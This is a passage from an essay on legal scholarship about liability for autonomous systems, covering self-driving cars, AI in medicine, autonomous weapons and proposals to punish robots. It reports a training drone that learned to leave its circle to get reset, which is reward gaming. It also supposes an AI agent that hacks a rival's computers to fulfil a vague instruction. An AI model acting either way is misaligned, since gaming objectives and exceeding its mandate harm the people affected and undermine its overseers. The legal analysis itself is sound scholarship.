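The driver bore some of the blame, because police found that she had been streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. But it also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. Uber's safety plan relied on a person watching a machine that almost never required intervention, which people do badly.

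In Tempe, the company paid and its employee was punished. Tort law makes this division likely, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A victim can collect from the company even if only the driver was careless. People who drive their own cars have no employer to pay for them. Elish describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers use the turn signal to approve each automated lane change. A driver who did so would formally have made the decision, even though the car had chosen the manoeuvre. This moral crumple zone would be unfair to the driver, who might also have to pay for a crash.

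### Doctors who defer to machines

Pilots and drivers get into trouble for relying on automation too much, but doctors may get into trouble for relying on it too little. Froomkin, Kerr and the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau made this argument at Stanford on 14 April 2018, with David Studdert as discussant, according to the programme of We Robot (2018). Froomkin had announced the draft that February in *New Paper 'When AIs Outperform Doctors'* (2018), and the *Arizona Law Review* published the article in 2019.

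*When AIs Outperform Doctors*, by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, starts with a machine-learning system that diagnoses better than the doctors in some specialty, such as radiology. Malpractice law requires a doctor to show the ordinary skill of a reasonably competent colleague, and going without a better tool becomes hard to defend once it is affordable. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million, plus $1 million for installation, but failing to use one would now often be malpractice because the cost per patient is low. In states that accept professional custom as a defence, doctors would not face this pressure until most of their specialty used the system.

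Doctors would then have a legal reason to defer to the machine. If it has a significantly better record, a doctor who wrongly overrules it will struggle to defend herself. Following it is legally safer, unless its diagnosis is so ludicrous that any reasonable doctor would have noticed.

Hospitals would at first pay for both the system and the doctors who check it, but would eventually want to spend less on the doctors. Students would avoid a specialty with few jobs, and human expertise would decline. The machines need that expertise because they learn to read scans from images that doctors have labelled. If someone invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can probably read its images straight away, but the software needs a new set of labelled images, and there might be too few radiologists left to label them. For skin cancer, engineers could photograph the same patch of skin with the old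 and new cameras and let the old system label the new picture. Doing the same with CT scans would expose many patients to extra radiation.

Errors would also become harder to catch. A surgeon who operates and finds no tumour learns quickly that the diagnosis was wrong, but a tumour that the system missed may go unnoticed for a long time. If machines also choose treatments and always prescribe a drug for a certain cancer, nobody will learn whether radiation would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues worry that nobody could be confident that the system was still accurate or would keep improving, though they do not claim that its accuracy must fall.

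Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care so that diagnosis requires meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit that this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to keep paying for doctors as well as machines. It could also harm some patients, since doctors will sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis. In his earlier work with Millar, Kerr had found it difficult to justify overruling a better machine. The later article argues for keeping doctors involved anyway, because their skills and the data they produce will help future patients. Today's patients would bear the risk, and Froomkin and colleagues accept that the law would have to balance their interests against those of future patients.

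A randomised experiment in *NEJM AI* provides some evidence for the legal pressure. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI system had detected it.

The weakest step is the prediction that demand for the doctors will collapse. AI tools for reading scans have spread, but Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions that year. However, doctors may lose skill even if they keep their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before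 the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workloads may explain some of the decline.

If the effect is real, a rule requiring "meaningful participation" may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The Polish doctors were still involved, and their unaided performance apparently got worse anyway. The rule might therefore have to make doctors diagnose some patients without help, or record their own opinion before seeing the machine's.

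### Control after the sale

A company can also keep control of a product after selling it. Smith's *Proximity-Driven Liability*, a separate working draft from November 2013, describes how sellers were gaining information about, access to and control over their products and customers. In 2007 an Apple update disabled iPhones that customers had unlocked without permission. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted unauthorised copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles.

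Smith argues that this "proximity" could expand sellers' duties to warn customers and update products, as Hubbard also thought. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law treats warning past customers as difficult and costly, but that is hard to argue for a company that updates its customers' software several times a month. For such a company, the burden of the precaution, *B* in Hand's formula, has fallen. Smith thinks companies may also be liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm. He expects uncertainty about these duties to make companies seek still more information and control, which could expand their duties further.

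In "An Internet of Torts", presented on 13 April 2018 with Sonia Katyal as discussant, Crootof examined what happens when companies use this control against their customers. She starts with car loans. *Introducing the Internet of Torts* explains that lenders used to wait for two or three missed payments before repossessing a car. Now they can install a device that stops the car from starting, and use it only days after a missed payment. The published article, *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof 2019), extends the concern to alarm systems and implanted medical devices, which can injure people if they suddenly stop working.

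These cases differ from those of Smart and colleagues, whose education theory of fault concerns failures to test and to explain. Here the device does what the company tells it to do, and the company can easily foresee that a person without a working car may be in danger. Suppose a lender disables a car and the owner dies after failing to reach a hospital in time. The lender will probably argue that the contract allowed it to disable the car, so it had no duty to keep the car running, and that the illness or the missed payment caused the death.

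Crootof proposes broadening how the law understands duty and causation, and in *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* she discusses new product liability law and fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of his own. She wants companies to be held accountable for the harm they foreseeably cause, and notes that earlier technologies also led to new law, including no-fault compensation for injured workers.

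A fiduciary duty would demand a lot of a lender, whose interest in getting paid conflicts with the borrower's interest in keeping the car. A narrower duty to warn the borrower, and to reactivate the car in an emergency, would prevent some of the worst harm at little cost. Courts would also have to reconcile Crootof's concern with Smith's, because the connection a company needs to send safety updates may also let it switch the product off. A duty to update could therefore strengthen the power that Crootof wants to restrain.

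### Making sure the victim gets paid

Some later papers discussed other routes to compensation. At the online conference in 2020, Silvia De Conca of Tilburg University presented "Bridging the liability gap using human-centered legal design", whose subtitle refers to three scenarios based on "liability from social contact". We Robot (2020) lists Ann Bartow as discussant. This doctrine of Italian law can impose contract-like duties on people who have no contract but whose relationship involves trust, such as a teacher and a pupil. It helps victims because in contract cases the defendant generally has to show that the failure was not its fault.

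"The European Approach to AI Liability", by Beatriz Botero Arcila, was on the We Robot programme in Boston on 30 September 2023, with Margot Kaminski as discussant (We Robot, 2023). Going by its subtitle, the paper examines whether the European Union's approach gives redress when AI violates fundamental rights. The European Commission had proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and a new AI Liability Directive in September 2022, and the EU was still considering both.

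Only the first, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law. It took effect in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It will cover products that companies place on the market after that date, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from their updates or from their failure to supply necessary security updates, which is close to what Smith anticipated.

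The directive still requires a defect, so it may not help a patient harmed when an expert robot with an excellent record makes one mistake. It also doesn't cover discrimination, because it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in a wider range of claims by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. People with such claims must rely mainly on national law.

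Even a good claim is worth little against a company that cannot pay, and the revised directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. "AI Risk Bonds: A Market-Based Mechanism for Governing Liability", by Gleb Papyshev, Sara Migliorini and Keith Jin Deng Chan, proposes a way to finance liability. The paper was part of the "Reimagining Accountability" panel at We Robot in Berlin on 24 April 2026, with Stanisław Tosza as discussant.

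## Can anyone be punished when an autonomous system does the harm?

Bonds and insurance can ensure that a victim gets paid, and an employer can pay damages for an employee's mistake. But a criminal court has to find someone to blame, and an employer cannot serve an employee's prison sentence. For most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove both a harmful act and *mens rea*, the mental state, such as intent or recklessness, that the crime requires. They must prove both beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an American tort plaintiff usually needs to show only that her version is more likely than not.

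Suppose a security company's patrol robot runs into a shopper in a wheelchair and kills her. Its operator acted with intent if he programmed it to hit her. He was reckless if he knew that it often failed to detect wheelchairs and sent it out among shoppers anyway. He was criminally negligent if he did not know about the fault because he never opened the safety notice describing it, and if that failure fell far below what a reasonable operator would do. American criminal codes commonly call this a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Ordinary negligence is not enough. A company that fails Hand's test by leaving out a $40 sensor owes damages, but few prosecutors would treat that misjudgement as a crime.

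If nobody foresaw what the robot did, the operator acted neither intentionally nor recklessly, and prosecutors would have to show that he was grossly negligent in failing to foresee it. Some statutory offences require no guilty mind, but these are mostly regulatory and carry modest penalties. Companies can also commit crimes, though courts usually rely on an employee's mental state to convict them. Only the safety driver was convicted over the Tempe crash, for endangerment, which requires recklessness in Arizona.

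### Commanders and autonomous weapons

At the first We Robot, on 22 April 2012, Oren Gross presented "When Machines Kill: Criminal Responsibility for International Crimes Committed by Lethal Autonomous Robots". The University of Miami School of Law's archive lists the paper under a panel on military robotics moderated by Bernard Oxman. International crimes include war crimes, such as deliberately attacking civilians. Gross's title attributes the crimes to the robots, which leaves open which people, if any, should answer for them.

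In some cases, there is clearly someone to punish. An officer who programs a weapon to attack a village full of civilians intends the crime, and one who releases a weapon in a crowded city, knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, is at least reckless. Crootof (2016) explains in *War torts*, a law review article, that a war crime must be "willful", meaning committed with intent or, for some violations, recklessly. She expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations that nobody intended or recklessly caused, and thinks that nobody should face criminal liability for these. She proposes making the state pay instead.

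Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander who failed to prevent or punish crimes by the forces under her control. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, writes in an essay for the Graduate Institute in Geneva that only individuals can commit war crimes, so responsibility will rest with the humans involved in deploying the weapon, for their own actions. The matter was still unsettled in August 2025, when Zamani (2025) wrote in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the debate over regulating such weapons had brought renewed attention to individual responsibility.

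Bo had examined the commander's state of mind in "The Human/Weapon Relationship in the Age of Autonomous Weapons", a paper on criminal responsibility for war crimes written for the April 2019 conference. Her abstract, published by We Robot (2019), describes several ways these weapons could alter that state of mind. They may be too complex and unpredictable for a commander to assess the risk of using them. A commander may also rely too heavily on their output (automation bias), or distrust them so much as to ignore relevant information. Bo asks how each of these affects the commander's awareness of risk and attitude towards it.

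A commander might approve a strike on a lorry carrying refugees because a targeting system labelled it a missile launcher. If months of correct labels have taught her to accept whatever the system reports, the possibility of an error may not have crossed her mind. In that case she was careless but not reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. She might also dismiss a correct warning about nearby civilians because the last ten warnings were false. She would have had the information, but she may honestly have believed that there was no danger.

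The outcome may also depend on the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. In a later article on that treaty, which the Asser Institute summarises in *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo finds that autonomy in targeting changes the conditions in which people make decisions, which significantly affects parts of the *mens rea* test.

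A test based on awareness gives commanders a reason not to learn how their weapons fail. Smart and colleagues devised their education theory of fault for civil cases, but it could partly solve this problem. If the developer must tell the army how often the system mislabels lorries, and the army must tell the commander, she can't easily claim she was unaware of the risk.

Bo proposes a treaty that requires human control and defines it as duties on particular people. According to the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*, she thinks it fair to convict someone for failing to stop an unlawful attack if that person had a legal duty to take precautions and was able to carry it out. But nobody can intervene when a weapon selects and hits a target within seconds or operates out of radio contact. Imposing the duty anyway would make the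 operator a moral crumple zone, a danger that Bo's discussant, Madeleine Elish, had described three years earlier.

Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, doubts that this gap in accountability is a good argument against the weapons. He notes that soldiers make mistakes too, partly because of biases and emotions that machines lack, and he expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, describes the gap as the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible when they have little or no control over the choice of targets. Heller's comparison is relevant to whether an army should use such weapons, but even if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a court still has to decide who is responsible for the mistakes they do make.

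### What people want to do to the machine

"Explaining the Punishment/Liability Gap of AI and Robots", a paper by Kyungsin Park, Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha and Chihyung Jeon for the 2020 online conference, examines whether the public might want to punish a robot when no person can be convicted. A March 2020 preprint by the same four researchers, *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots* (Lima and Jeon, 2020), reports a survey of 3,315 American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A later version appeared in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* in 2021 under a new title.

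Each participant read one of four stories adapted from real cases. In the two medical stories, one patient died after an injection of the wrong dose, and another suffered brain damage after a doctor sent him home too early. In the two war stories, one soldier shot an unarmed couple, and another killed sixteen women and children and reported them as enemy combatants. The researchers randomly varied whether the doctor was a human, a robot or an AI program, and whether the soldier was a human or a robot. They also varied whether the doctor or soldier acted alone or under human supervision.

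Participants then rated the doctor or soldier from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very") for responsibility, punishment deserved and awareness of the consequences. They gave the same ratings to the supervisor, owner, programmer and manufacturer if the doctor or soldier was a machine, and to the supervisor and employer if human.

Participants wanted some punishment for the machines, though about one point less than for a human who had done the same thing, and 0.42 to 0.50 points less than for the people and companies behind the machines. The difference in how much responsibility they assigned to the machines and to those people and companies was smaller, at 0.17 to 0.29 points. Participants thought the machines had little or no awareness of their own actions.

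In a separate set of questions, participants rejected the idea that a machine could be made to suffer as retribution or was susceptible to punishment. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which would leave a court with nothing to collect as a fine. But they agreed that a machine could learn from its mistakes. People want to punish machines but don't think it would work, which Lima and Jeon call the "punishment gap". They suggest that machines might hold insurance policies funded by the companies and people behind them, or that several of these parties might be jointly liable.

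The wording may have produced some of the desire to punish. The researchers advertised the task as "How Would You Punish These Offenders?", which presents the robot as an offender before anyone has read the story. An average above zero doesn't show that most participants wanted punishment, since a minority with strong views could produce it. The researchers used "punishment" to cover both criminal and civil liability, but participants may have pictured imprisonment or scrapping the robot. The researchers acknowledge that the sample did not represent the American population.

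Even a better survey couldn't establish that a robot has *mens rea*, which depends on what the law requires and on facts about the robot. Public opinion matters more to whether people will accept a verdict as legitimate, which is why the researchers asked about it. It may also help predict whom jurors will blame. When a human supervised the machine, participants wanted more punishment for the supervisor and less for the manufacturer, owner and programmer. This gives some experimental support to Elish's concern that the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, though a supervisor with real control may deserve more of it.

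### Revenge on the robot

Christina Mulligan had already argued that the law should take the desire to punish robots seriously. According to the We Robot agenda, she presented "Revenge Against Robots" at Stanford on 14 April 2018, with Kate Darling as discussant. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) set out open questions about this desire and cited both her article and the survey.

The published version of *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan 2018) starts from the limits of compensation. If a generous charity paid all accident victims quickly and in full, a driver who hit a pedestrian could walk away and never think about her again. The pedestrian would have her money but might still feel wronged. She would lack what Mulligan calls "satisfaction", the restoration of her standing relative to the person who hurt her. An apology or a public judgment can provide it, and sometimes revenge can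 too.

Mulligan's main example is a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and its programmers cannot explain it. Mulligan thinks the robot itself is the best candidate for the proximate cause of the damage, much as we might say that a dog bit the postman. Someone else could still pay for the windows, but their owner may not be able to redirect her anger at whoever the law holds liable.

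Mulligan argues that the victim's satisfaction is a reason to act against a robot whether or not the robot can be morally guilty. A robot as blameworthy as a human deserves punishment, and one that is like a rock deserves nothing but also has no claim to be left alone. She would make the revenge a formal proceeding, partly because Darling had argued that cruelty to lifelike robots might make people crueller. A court could order the owner to forfeit the robot or hand it to the victim to use or destroy, which would revive the medieval practice of "noxal surrender". For expensive robots, a court could instead order someone to examine the code or erase the memory.

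Psychological research gives this proposal limited support. Mulligan cites research in which revenge satisfied people when the wrongdoer understood why he was suffering, and other research in which it prolonged their anger. A robot may be unable to show that understanding, so she relies on a court publicly recognising the wrong. But a court could do that without anyone breaking the robot, by criticising the manufacturer or merely stating that the victim had been wronged. The survey participants also doubted that machines can be made to suffer in retribution, which is another reason to question how satisfying the revenge would be.

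The punishment would also fall on the owner, who may have done nothing wrong. Mulligan compares this with civil forfeiture, in which American police seize property linked to crimes, and accepts much of the criticism of that practice. She responds that an autonomous robot causes the harm itself, whereas a seized car is only a tool, and that the threat of losing a robot would encourage owners to train it carefully. This doesn't make the loss fairer to an owner who did train the robot carefully. Destroying the robot early could also hurt the victim, because its memory may contain the evidence she needs to sue its maker.

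### Changing what the robot does next

The day before Mulligan spoke, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey presented "Remedies for Robots" in a session of short talks. In the version published in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, they ask what a court should order after a robot has caused harm (Lemley and Casey 2019). They discuss damages, which compensate the victim, and injunctions, which order someone to do or stop doing something. Both can also deter future harm.

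"Remedies for Robots" begins with a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. It improved for a while, then began to turn away near the edge and leave the circle. The engineers eventually traced this to their tests. Whenever the drone had left the circle, they had switched it off, carried it back inside and started again, so the software had learned that leaving was the quickest way back to the centre.

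Suppose the software minimises the drone's flying time. To use invented numbers, flying from near the edge to the centre takes 30 seconds, while leaving the circle takes 5, after which a person carries the drone back. A 10-second penalty for leaving would raise the 5 seconds to 15, so the drone would still leave. A 40-second penalty would keep it inside. If a court fined the owner, the fine would not affect this calculation unless an engineer changed the software. This is what Lemley and Casey mean when they say that robots will respond to sanctions only if their algorithms take them into account. Deterrence of humans, by contrast, can rely on most people's fear of prison.

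Injunctions are also hard to apply to robots. "Stay inside the circle" is clear to a person, but someone has to translate it into code, and the drone's engineers had already taught it the wrong lesson with a procedure that looked sensible. Engineers who don't know how a system reaches its decisions may not know how to make it obey. Making a designer or owner pay damages might not prevent the next accident, because one who behaved reasonably may have nothing to correct. Lemley and Casey suggest putting less emphasis on moral guilt and more on no-fault compensation. They also raise the possibility of a "robot death penalty", which would permanently shut down a system that misbehaved in certain ways, and note that companies have already retired some misbehaving robots.

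The translation problem is less serious if the court addresses the company. A judge can order the drone's maker to ground it until it passes a test, and let the engineers decide how to get it to pass. But a cautious company may keep a useful machine out of service for a long time. The death penalty is harder to defend for software. As Hubbard noted, the same code runs in every unit sold, so scrapping one robot may leave thousands with the same fault. Shutting them all down would work, but this resembles a product recall more than a punishment, and a regulator could order it without deciding whether the robot had done wrong.

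Mulligan's mildest sanction, examining the code and erasing the memory, might give the victim some official recognition and prevent the harm from happening again. It also fits the one benefit of punishing machines that the survey participants accepted, that a machine can learn from its mistakes.

### Surgeons, criminals and hybrid intention

Later papers returned to the liability of people. "Legal Aspects of the Development of AI in Medicine", by Igor Vuletić and Ivan Koprivčić, was on the programme at We Robot in Boston on 30 September 2023, with Nicholson Price as discussant. According to its subtitle, it concerns who is liable when an autonomous robot surgeon makes a mistake in treatment.

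*The Challenges of Human-Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* considers the criminal liability of those who build, program, supervise or use a robot. If a patient died, prosecutors might charge the supervising surgeon with manslaughter for ignoring an alarm. If she had no reason to intervene, they would have to look for a gross failure among the people who built and tested the robot. Small errors by several engineers could together cause a death without any one error being serious enough for a conviction.

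Criminal liability is less of a problem when someone deliberately uses a robot to commit a crime, because that person has the necessary intent. In the conference draft *Robot-Facilitated Crime*, Panattoni (2025) argues that scholars have neglected such cases, partly because few are on record. In one case, Spanish police in 2022 seized underwater drones that smugglers had designed to carry drugs. Panattoni discussed the draft with Elizabeth Joh in Windsor, Ontario, on 5 April 2025, according to the conference programme (We Robot, 2025).

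Panattoni denies that robots can be criminals or accomplices, because criminal responsibility requires consciousness, understanding and moral reasoning. She notes that Gabriel Hallevy is among the few scholars open to convicting them. Mulligan's dilemma does not refute Panattoni's position. It may show that nothing forbids us to smash a robot, but convicting a defendant also means declaring it guilty, which would be false of a rock.

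The draft considers whether the law should punish people more severely for using robots to commit crimes. An Italian bill of May 2024 proposed a longer sentence for any crime in which AI served as a deceptive means, hindered the victim's or the state's defence, or made the consequences worse. Panattoni finds this too broad, since judges might increase sentences merely because a criminal had used AI. Italy nevertheless enacted a general provision of this kind in September 2025. She is more sympathetic to increases for particular crimes where evidence shows robots make the harm worse, and thinks killings and injuries might qualify. A robot can attack from a distance or injure several people at once, and such attacks could reduce public trust in robots generally.

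The argument from trust is the weaker of the two, since it would justify a longer sentence by an effect on public opinion that nobody has measured. Panattoni also considers a new offence, modelled on laws against distributing malware, of turning an ordinary robot into a weapon. The offence would let police act before anyone got hurt, but its drafters would have to define "weapon" carefully, because a delivery robot can injure someone without any modification.

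Some cases fall between that of the smuggler, who intends the crime, and that of the surgeon, who intends no harm, because a person chooses the goal and a machine chooses the means. "Intention, But Hybrid: A New Test for Posthuman Agents", by Janko Munjić of the Appellate Court and the law faculty in Kragujevac, Serbia, was on the We Robot programme in Berlin on 24 April 2026. Any such test has to specify how much of the intention must belong to a person. Suppose a salesman tells an AI agent to find out who a rival's customers are, and the agent breaks into the rival's computers. The salesman wanted the list but never thought about hacking. If a court could combine his goal with the agent's choice of method, it could convict him of a crime he had not considered. Otherwise, people could profit from crimes by keeping their instructions vague, and prosecutors would have to prove that those people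 knew what the agent was likely to do.
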